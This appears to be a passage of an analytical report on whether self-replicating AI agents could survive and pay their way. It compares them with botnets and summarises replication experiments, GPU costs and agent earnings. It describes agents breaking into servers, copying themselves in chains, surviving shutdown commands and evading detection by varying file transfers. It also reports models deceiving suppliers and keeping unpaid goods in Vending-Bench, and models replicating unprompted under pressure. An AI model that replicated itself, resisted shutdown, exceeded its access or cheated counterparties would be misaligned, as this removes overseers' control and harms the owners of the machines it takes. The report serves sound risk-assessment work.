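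In January 2026, Synthient disclosed the weakness in proxy services that had let the Kimwolf botnet spread quickly. According to Krebs on Security, dozens of services then fixed it, and the botnet broke into smaller pieces whose attacks were easier to manage. In March, authorities seized servers belonging to four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, which together had more than three million devices. Canadian police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May.

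In August, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a new version of the Kimwolf botnet that had been active since February, with a command system designed to withstand domain seizures. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, it is unclear whether the original group or someone else built the new version.

A botnet can also change hands. Krebs on Security's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026) reported that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot in January 2026 suggesting they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. OODA Loop's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet* reported that Google had already warned that BADBOX 2.0 could be used for ransomware or denial-of-service attacks. This parallels the argument that survival matters because harm may come later. A botnet that has earned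 half a cent per box per day can become much more harmful as soon as someone gives it different orders.

### The cases compared

Adding the sizes below would count some boxes more than once, because they carry several kinds of malware at once. XLab, for example, found Aisuru and Kimwolf on the same devices.

| Case | Largest published size and its basis | Lifetime | Estimated damage | What ended or reduced it |
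|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Over 7 million addresses in late 2009, from sinkholes; estimates of machines reach 15 million | From November 2008; still found in 2017 | $72 million taken by the scareware scheme; cleanup costs unknown | Loss of its command domains in 2009, then slow cleaning and replacement of machines |
| WannaCry | Hundreds of thousands of computers, from estimates made during the outbreak | Main outbreak lasted days; altered versions circulated for years | Hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion, from outside estimates | Registration of the domain it checked, and patching |
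| NotPetya | No reliable total; Maersk reinstalled about 49,000 machines | Most damage within hours | Over $10 billion, from a White House estimate | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their networks |
| Mirai | About 600,000 devices, inferred from their scanning traffic | From August 2016; descendants still active in 2026 | No agreed total; major websites unreachable for hours | Guilty pleas in 2017 stopped the authors but not users of the published code |
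| Emotet | Over 1.6 million computers in under ten months, from investigators | 2014 to January 2021, and again from November 2021 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, from the US Justice Department | Server seizure and remote deletion, which kept it away for ten months |
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices, from company investigations | Disclosed in March 2025; successor disrupted in November 2026 | No reliable total for advertising fraud | Sinkholes, app blocking and a lawsuit; operators reused parts in BADBOX 3.0 |
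| Aisuru | No separate figure; over 3 million devices with three other botnets, from court documents | From late 2024 | Tens of thousands of dollars for some victims; no total | Server seizure in March 2026 |
| Kimwolf | 1.83 million addresses in one day, from a partial sinkhole; device estimates exceed 1 million or 2 million | From October 2025; new version reported in August 2026 | Tens of thousands of dollars for some victims; no total | Disclosure of its route in January 2026, server seizure in March and an arrest in May; not ended |

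Size and lifetime are poor predictors of damage in these cases. NotPetya has the highest damage estimate and one of the shortest lives, while BADBOX 2.0 held more than 10 million devices and has no damage total. Damage depended more on what the malware did on each machine, and whose machine it was, than on how many machines it held. But eight famous cases can't establish a general correlation, and people remember malware partly because it was large or destructive.

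### What carries over to AI copies

Most AI copies would probably be removed faster than Conficker was. The worm was a small program that used little processing power, so the owner of an infected PC might never notice it. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments keeps two data-centre GPUs busy. Those GPUs are expensive, and somebody usually checks what they are running.

The comparison is closer for small models on household devices like those Zhou and Freeman tested. The television-box botnets show that millions of people own compromised devices they never repair. A box that runs a language model all day may become hot or too slow to play video, giving its owner a reason to unplug it. No one has measured this, so the removal rate for such copies could be anywhere from Conficker's fraction of a percent per day to much higher.

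Another difference is that conventional worms rely on fixed methods. Conficker kept growing for more than two years after the patch, so Guan and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that patching a worm's limited set of flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. Conficker did eventually run out of machines it could enter. An AI copy that can devise new methods could move on to machines with different flaws, as Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm did in a small test network. The peak size of a worm with fixed methods is therefore a poor guide to where an adaptive population would stop growing.

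When malware populations have adapted, people have made the changes. After the Kimwolf botnet lost a command domain on 4 December 2025, its operators had a version with new domains running by 6 December. A botnet and its operators are therefore a better precedent for an adaptive AI population than a worm alone. This precedent also suggests that a single takedown would rarely be enough to stop such a population.

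The largest difference is in reliance on command servers. Sinkholing made Conficker nearly harmless while millions of copies were still running, because those copies needed commands to act and received none. An AI copy that carries its own model and goals can act without commands, so defenders could not disarm it by seizing a domain and would have to find and stop each copy. An agent that relies on a commercial model is more like a conventional botnet in this respect, since the model's provider can cut it off.

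The absence of an operator could also help defenders. Emotet came back because its operators, or people working with them, rebuilt it. If defenders stopped every copy of an AI population that had no human backers, nobody would have a motive to restart it. However, someone else could use open-weight models and published agent software to start a similar population, as other criminals built botnets from Mirai's code.

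Conficker and the malware on television boxes were slow to clean up more because of the machines' owners than because of the software. The owners suffered little, often didn't know about the infection, and had no easy way to remove it. An AI copy on the same kind of machine would benefit from the same neglect as long as it stayed unobtrusive. As with WannaCry and NotPetya, an AI attack that took an hour would be over before most defenders could respond.

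## What replication experiments have measured

Researchers have tested whether language-model agents can replicate since at least 2023, when ARC Evals examined GPT-4 before its release. Nearly all the results concern whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself, how often it succeeds and how long it takes. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the population model's copying rate but almost none about its removal rate.

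### Copying when access is already given

In two studies from Fudan University in Shanghai, agents did not have to break in to the place where the copy would run, because the researchers gave them access. In the first study, from 2024, agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in 50% of trials, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) succeeded in 90%. An essay on that study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, criticises gaps in the study's statistics but finds the result partly concerning, because both models were weaker than the leading ones of the time.

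In the 2025 follow-up, Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. Some systems also found ways to survive a shutdown command, but a single command is much easier to survive than a security team that keeps looking for copies. Air and colleagues reported that an agent using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided replication into parts and tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks covered obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a protected system, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time.

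Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds in 7% of attempts would score about 52%. This is a reasonable way to measure danger if an agent can keep trying, but outside the laboratory its failed attempts might attract attention.

Persistence was among the weakest areas. The models struggled to set up deployments that would keep running reliably and to pass the identity checks that some providers require. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Their persistence tasks test whether an agent can set up a deployment that ought to last, but not how long it would last while people tried to remove it.

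RepliBench also scores each skill separately, but an agent can be fairly good at every step and still rarely finish the whole sequence. Palisade Research's experiments in May 2026 showed how much difference this makes.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues gave an agent a single prompt and no further help. It had to break into a named server, obtain login details, and install a model and the program around it. Each test server had one of four common types of web flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could copy itself again.

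The Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model rather than themselves. The researchers included them to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they are as capable.

| Model | What it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
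| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

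Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each model had only 36 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%. The comparison between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is less certain. Both reached 33%, but the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%.

Refusals account for the difference between the last two columns. A person who wants copies can try again after a refusal, so the rate excluding refusals is the better guide to what they could achieve. The share of all runs is closer to what would happen if someone gave the instruction only once.

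Most of the failures came after the break-in. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. The largest drop in success came when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent assigned to do the copying. The older 35-billion-parameter model gained control in 36% of runs and never completed a copy. Air and colleagues attribute the later failures mainly to agents running out of working memory and file transfers timing out, which better software around the model might fix.

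These runs also show why separate skill scores can mislead. In the largest Qwen model's runs against the first target, at least half of the attempts that reached any given step completed it, and most steps had success rates above 75%. Failures at the individual steps still added up to an overall failure rate of 81%.

### Copies that make copies

A population can grow only if the copies can also copy themselves. To test whether they can, Air and colleagues took copies that the largest Qwen model had made and directed them at new servers with different flaws. The success rate, excluding refusals, was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. The copies kept most of the original's abilities, so the lower rates may reflect the new targets rather than deterioration in the copies.

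Each of these rates is for one step, because the researchers restarted the experiment from a working copy. Multiplying 19%, 9% and 6% gives about a 0.1% chance of completing all three steps with a single attempt at each. In a variant where the agents launched the next step themselves, the largest Qwen model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

The best-known result comes from a separate test with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model on the Canadian one with a single prompt. It broke into the second machine, copied itself there and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then ended the experiment, with the last copy still working and able to continue.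 One completed chain proves that such a sequence is possible, but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They gave the machines weaknesses common in real company networks. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations.

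That is equivalent to doubling about every day and a half from a single machine, although growth in such a small network must slow as targets run out. The worm spread more slowly than Palisade's chain but faced a harder task, because it had no advance information about what it would find on each machine.

Only some of the 20.4 copies could have kept running without the others. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the language model there. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding program, which sent its requests to a GPU machine elsewhere in the network. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine controlled the worm, but defenders who found and disabled all the GPU machines would have left the remaining copies without a model. The number of infected machines is therefore higher than the number of independent copies.

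The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. This supports the argument that an adaptive population could outlast a patch, because new flaws keep appearing. Such a population could also exploit flaws that have been published but not yet repaired, a delay that lasts months for many organisations.

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, built in features to contain it, and withheld parts of their method from the paper. These choices were responsible, but they limit what the experiment can show about persistence. A worm with no means of hiding might be easy to find, and a criminal's version would probably be harder to detect. The seven-day runs measured how far the worm spread but did not test how long it could survive against a security team.

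### Small models on cheap hardware

The copies in both experiments relied on GPUs, which most household devices lack. Zhou and Freeman studied how much of the replication process small models could complete without data-centre hardware. They tested different parts separately, but never all together.

The study's hardware test measured whether a model could work out how to run AI on an unfamiliar machine. According to a Chinese news article on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine hardware types when installing a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The machines included a Mac, a computer with a gaming GPU, and a small circuit-board computer.

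*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another test, for which the researchers bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer would take nearly half an hour. The researchers set this up themselves, and the test involved no self-copying.

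Splitting a model this way could make each copy more fragile. Every box held a different part, so a copy needed all 15 to run. If each box had a 1% chance of going offline on a given day, there would be a 14% chance of losing at least one of the 15. The copy would then stop unless another box could take over the missing part.

The researchers tested the full copying cycle on eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. They planted a worm on one machine, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to each and start a model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller models they tested could do individual steps but could not combine them.

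Even the test in which GLM-5.2 succeeded had two large simplifications, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The simulated devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying of a smaller model from a separate server. The smaller model did not control its own spread, and switching off the server would have stopped any further copying.

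Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The population model uses a constant copying rate, but this experiment suggests that the rate could rise as a population learns, without any change to the AI model itself.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. As of early December, no published test appears to have shown a small model completing the cycle. Even if one does, success on simulated devices without logins would not show that it could spread among real devices, which is harder. The researchers say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

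### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns size. Commenting on Palisade's experiments, an expert told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same storage per parameter as Palisade's largest Qwen model, a model that size would take up about 5,000 gigabytes, roughly 40 times as much as the Qwen model, and would need a data centre to run.

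Air and colleagues reply that smaller models are improving quickly. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU, did as well in their tests as GPT-5.4, a commercial model much more recent than those that had failed completely a few months earlier. The objection therefore applies to copies of the leading models but not to copies of smaller ones. Size still matters for the smaller models, though. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with more than two million devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips.

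The same Live Science expert argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could notice the transfers, the heavy GPU use and the scanning for new targets. But they add that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal at organisations that work with AI. They also say their agents varied in how they copied files and configured machines, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for.

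The strength of the traffic objection depends on where the copies run. A 119-gigabyte transfer may look ordinary between two servers at an AI company, but a large file passing between two television boxes in different homes would look odd. Zhou and Freeman accept this point and, according to Stanciuc, suggest that internet providers could detect such transfers and isolate infected customers. But detection helps only if someone acts on it, and Conficker infections declined no faster in countries where providers were supposed to warn customers. None of these experiments measured how many transfers a real monitoring system would catch.

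Critics most often complain that the targets were unrealistic. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the machines required no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

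Kurtzer is right that the Anthropic experiment did not test hacking, and his doubt about self-replication is reasonable because the model in charge never moved. But these points don't apply equally to the other experiments. Palisade's agents had to break in, and Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. Guan and colleagues' worm had to find a way into different kinds of machine.

Palisade's targets were also much easier than most real ones. They lacked defensive layers and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues answer that models' hacking abilities are advancing separately and that their study mainly shows what can happen after a break-in. This is a fair defence, but it means that the 81% for Opus 4.6 can't be used to estimate how often an agent would succeed against a defended server. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, so later models would probably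 do better on the same targets.

The instructions to spread matter mainly if the concern is an AI system that starts replicating unprompted, and other experiments provide some evidence on that. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate. This shows what models may do in one kind of artificial situation, but it can't be used to estimate how often that situation would arise.

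Anthropic says it has found no fully uncontrolled replicator outside the laboratory so far, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (凤凰网, 2026). This fits the critics' view that real conditions are much harder than the tests, but it is weaker evidence about the future because the models that do well in these tests are only months old.

### From copying to survival

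A population of copies can grow even if most replication attempts fail. Suppose a copy tries to replicate every 54 minutes, the average time per step in Palisade's four-machine chain, and succeeds 6% of the time, the rate on the third target. It would make a new copy about every 15 hours, so the population would grow if copies lasted longer than that on average. At a success rate of 33%, they would need to last only about three hours.

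This calculation assumes that there is always another equally weak server with a suitable GPU, that the agent already knows its address, and that failed attempts take no longer than successful ones. If finding each new server took 30 days, a copy would have to last more than a month to replace itself. Nobody has measured the time needed to find a target, which could matter far more than whether the success rate is 6% or 33%.

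The household case is more sensitive to removal because copying is slower. Zhou and Freeman expect making each copy to take a day or more. If the population doubled every three days without removals, each copy would make about 0.23 new ones per day, and a removal rate above that would shrink the population. Conficker's rate of decline was less than a hundredth of that threshold, though AI copies on television boxes may be easier to notice.

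To measure the removal rate, researchers could leave copies running on a closed network while a security team tried to find them, and record how long each one lasted. About 100 removals would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%, if the removals were independent. At a rate of 0.1 removals per copy per day, that would take about 1,000 copy-days, for example 100 copies running for ten days, with each removed copy replaced. The result would apply only to that agent, network and security team.

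None of these studies has measured damage either. They recorded whether agents could get into machines and make copies, but not what a copy would do to its victims afterwards, so the number of infected machines doesn't show how much harm the copies would cause.

| Study | Copying | Survival over time | Survival against active defenders | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan studies, 2024 and 2025 | 50% and 90% of trials for two models; later, 11 of 32 systems | Not measured | Not measured; some systems survived a shutdown command | Not measured |
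| RepliBench, Black and colleagues | Separate skills only; best model above 50% in 15 of 20 task families | Setup tasks only, with weak results | Not measured | Not measured |
| Palisade, Air and colleagues | Up to 81% for an agent copying another model and 33% for one copying itself | Not measured; the four-machine chain ran for 2 hours 41 minutes | Not measured | Not measured |
| AI worm, Guan and colleagues | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | Not measured separately; runs lasted seven days | Not measured | Not measured |
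| Small devices, Zhou and Freeman | 8 of 9 hardware types; all eight simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

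## What it costs to keep copies running

Researchers supplied the hardware in all of these experiments. Outside a laboratory, a copy needs a computer for as long as it runs, and somebody pays for it. The copy can run on rented, bought or hijacked hardware, or it can leave the model on a company's servers and pay for each request through an account.

### Renting, buying and paying by the request

Air and colleagues put the price of one A100, the data-centre GPU that runs their smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. Running a copy continuously for a year (8,760 hours) therefore costs about $8,800 to $17,500. The largest Qwen model needs two H100s, a faster chip, which cost $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year.

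Market prices in late 2026 were still within that range. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 an hour for an H100 at the end of November, or about $52,000 a year for two. Prices vary widely with the seller and the method of measurement. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October buyers were paying $2.74 an hour on one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A later update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's cloud service at $5.97 an hour per H100 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, or about $105,000 a year for two.

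Narahari (2026) notes in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* that some rentals cost less than $2 an hour, but these are interruptible, which means the provider can take the machine back when it wants to. For a copy running on one, interruption is one more cause of removal.

Besides money, a renter needs an account, a way to pay, and an available machine. In early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If the cloud account is stolen, its owner gets the bill and has a reason to find out what is running.

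Buying a GPU makes sense only for a copy that is likely to last. A single H100 card costs $25,000 to $35,000, excluding the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs. At $2.95 an hour, the same money pays for 12 to 16 months of rental. At a removal rate of 0.1 per day, a copy would almost never last that long. Somebody also has to take delivery of the card, install it and pay for electricity, which makes ownership difficult for an AI system without human helpers.

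A copy that uses a commercial model needs only a cheap server and pays the provider by the token. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. An agent that reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 each day would pay $30 a day, which is within the price range of a rented A100 and buys the use of a much stronger model. The agent also pays almost nothing while idle, whereas a rented GPU costs the same even when it isn't being used. The weakness is that the provider can close the account.

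### The break-even condition

A population that pays its own way has to cover two costs: running the copies it has and replacing the ones it loses. Suppose each copy costs c dollars a day to run, and each replacement costs R dollars, including failed attempts and any prepaid rent that disappears with the old copy. At a removal rate of d, the population has to replace a fraction d of its copies every day. It keeps its size without outside money only if the average daily income per copy, y, satisfies

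y > c + dR

For example, an A100 at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day. If a replacement costs $200 and the removal rate is 0.1 per day, each copy has to earn more than $56 a day. At a removal rate of 0.5, it has to earn more than $136. Defenders can therefore bankrupt a population by removing copies faster, even if they can't block its income. A growing population needs even more income because it also has to pay for additional copies.

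Most ways of earning money also take time to start. If a copy earns nothing for its first T days, only a fraction e^(−dT) of a stable population is old enough to have an income, and the condition becomes

y × e^(−dT) > c + dR

With a two-week delay and a removal rate of 0.1, about a quarter of the copies are earning at any time, so each of those has to bring in about $227 a day instead of $56.

The condition applies to a population that pays its costs from current income. A population with savings or a human backer can run at a loss until the money runs out, and $10,000 from a single theft would pay for an A100 at $36 a day for about nine months.

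### What AI agents have earned

AI agents have so far done badly at running real businesses without help. *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a test by Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses. The 15 online businesses in the test made 12 sales between them, and all of them lost money, from $18 to $503 each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test. Three of the newest commercial models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, card payments, web hosting and email, and ran them for 77 hours without help. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

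Renting an A100 for 77 hours costs $77 to $154, so a copy would have needed that much profit to pay for its machine. But three days is very little time for a new business to find customers, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. An uncontrolled copy might earn money more easily by ignoring such rules, but it would have to do without the bank accounts and payment services that Andon Labs provided.

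Agents do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and records its bank balance after one simulated year. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

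GPT-6 Astra's profit of about $15,000 would cover a year's rent on an A100 at most of the prices Air and colleagues give, but the model runs only on its provider's servers. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed copying in Zhou and Freeman's test, ended with $8,314, a profit of about $7,800. That would not cover a year's rent on even the cheapest A100, and the model is too large to run on a single A100.

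Paying by the token looks more affordable. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a full run. At Claude Opus 4.6's output price, those tokens would cost $1,500 to $2,500, less than the $8,018 Opus 4.6 finished with. Input tokens would add to the cost, since an agent resends much of its history with each request.

None of this income is real, and some models detect that. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th because it spent much of the year trying to work out whether it was in a test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a likely trap, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank is therefore weak evidence that it would do badly with real customers.

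Some of the simulated profit came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. In real trade, cheating could raise income for a while, but it would give suppliers and banks a reason to stop dealing with the agent.

Paid remote work is another possible source of money. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Clients who pay less may accept lower-quality work, so an agent could probably sell some. It would first have to find those clients and pass the identity checks that the models in RepliBench struggled with.

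### Why the size of the cybercrime market is a poor guide

Copies might earn more from crime than from honest work. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center totalled $16.6 billion for 2024. One per cent of that would rent about 3,200 pairs of H100s for a year at November 2026 prices, so the money available is large compared with the cost of running copies.

But the total doesn't measure how much a newcomer could take. Victims' losses can be far larger than criminals' income, as with NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage but had almost no way of collecting money. Criminals also have expenses, such as paying people to move stolen funds. Established groups already compete for the same victims, and Guan and colleagues describe cybercrime as an industrialised business. Assuming that an AI population would win 1% of this market therefore assumes most of what the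 estimate is supposed to establish.

Income from actual criminal operations is more informative. GreedyRat's operators took in an estimated $70,000 a month, which would rent about 16 pairs of H100s. Conficker's scareware scheme brought in $72 million, enough to rent about 1,400 pairs for a year, but it relied on one of the largest botnets ever seen. The two cases differ by a factor of more than 80, and experienced people ran both.

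### Whether hijacked hardware makes spread free

Most of this arithmetic does not apply to a population that never pays for hardware. Guan and colleagues argue that because their worm runs on stolen computing power, the attacker's "marginal cost per new infection is zero". This is correct for monetary cost. If c and R are both zero, the population needs no income, and it grows whenever its copying rate exceeds its removal rate.

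As Guan and colleagues point out, ordinary worms have the same advantage. It has never let them spread without limit. Conficker used its machines for free and still stopped growing when it ran out of ones it could enter. The newer part of their argument is about labour. Until now, tailoring an attack to one target took skilled people, so attackers saved such attacks for valuable victims. A worm that tailors its own attacks could enter many machines that a fixed program could not.

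Breaking into a machine doesn't guarantee the ability to run a model on it. In the worm experiment, only machines with a suitable GPU could hold the model, and weaker machines sent their requests to those. Suppose one of these GPUs produces 1,000 tokens a second and 50 copies share it equally, so each gets 20. Another 450 infections would cost the attacker nothing, but if all 500 copies shared the GPU, each would get only 2 tokens a second.

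Air and colleagues note that few machines are suitable. The owners of those machines also lose the most money when an intruder occupies them. An H100 that could earn $2.95 an hour costs its owner about $71 a day in lost rental, while an infected television box costs its owner a little electricity.

Household devices are plentiful, but they have little computing power. The Anthropic researchers estimate that a botnet of more than two million devices would match about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s costs about $2,800 a day, so the computing power of each hijacked device is worth roughly a seventh of a cent per day. GreedyRat's operators earned up to half a cent per box per day by selling bandwidth. A criminal who controls such a botnet therefore has little financial reason to run AI on it. The remaining candidates are people with other motives and AI systems acting on their own.

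### Cheaper ability on scarcer chips

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling very quickly, but the chips that provide it have become harder to get and more expensive to rent.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

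Other estimates of how fast the cost is falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the drop at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The earlier estimates it cites range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. Even the slowest estimated rate would cut the cost by two-thirds in a year.

Hardware, by contrast, has become more expensive. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that memory prices jumped too. On one trading platform, the hourly H100 rate rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, though it fluctuated considerably within that month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand prices for four GPU models by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius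 (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). The H100 dates from 2022, and chips of that age normally get cheaper.

The shortage comes from rising demand, not from a fall in the number of chips. According to summaries on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but demand grew faster than supply.

Both trends are possible because a task's cost is the hardware time it needs multiplied by the hourly price of the hardware. If the hourly price rises by 38%, as it did in those H100 contracts, and the task's cost still falls 13-fold, the task must need about 18 times less hardware time, leaving aside changes in sellers' profit margins. Better models and software account for much of that reduction.

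An agent that pays by the token gets these savings at once, because each task costs it less. A copy that runs its own model still has to rent a whole GPU, so a 13-fold fall in the cost of a benchmark answer won't reduce its $8,800 annual rent to $680. Instead, it gets a better model on the same hardware. Providers keep their prices low partly by serving many customers from the same chips, which a lone copy can't do.

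Open models that run on consumer hardware have improved quickly. The best ones that run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments fit on a high-end gaming card.

The trend may not continue down to television boxes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that below some size, a model is probably too small to be a strong general agent, however well it is trained, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. A copy has to deal with failed installations and unfamiliar machines for weeks, so its costs may fall more slowly than estimates based on benchmarks.

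### What the money keeps running

The cost of one self-sufficient copy, which carries its own model, rises steeply with the model's size. The last row below assumes the 5,000 gigabytes estimated earlier for a model with 5 trillion parameters, spread over H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This figure covers only the weights, so the real requirement would be higher.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Cost |
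|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 television boxes | About $825 to buy, plus electricity |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $8,800 to $17,500 a year to rent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | About $52,000 a year to rent |
| A model with 5 trillion parameters | At least 63 H100s | About $1.6 million a year to rent |

The cheapest copy can last a long time on very little money, but it runs too slowly to do much. At the 0.39 tokens a second that Zhou and Freeman measured, the 15 boxes would take almost five years to write the 60 million tokens of a short Vending-Bench run. If the boxes are hijacked, the copy can take that long because it has no rent to pay.

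A population could rent enough A100s to run 93 to 186 copies of Qwen3.6-27B for the price of running one copy of the largest model. The smaller copies would also be harder to eliminate because they could run in separate places, while the large model needs dozens of linked GPUs that all have to keep working. Cheap computing therefore helps small models survive before it helps large ones. A population could afford a strong model sooner only by using it through a provider's account.

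## How cloud and model providers find and remove abuse

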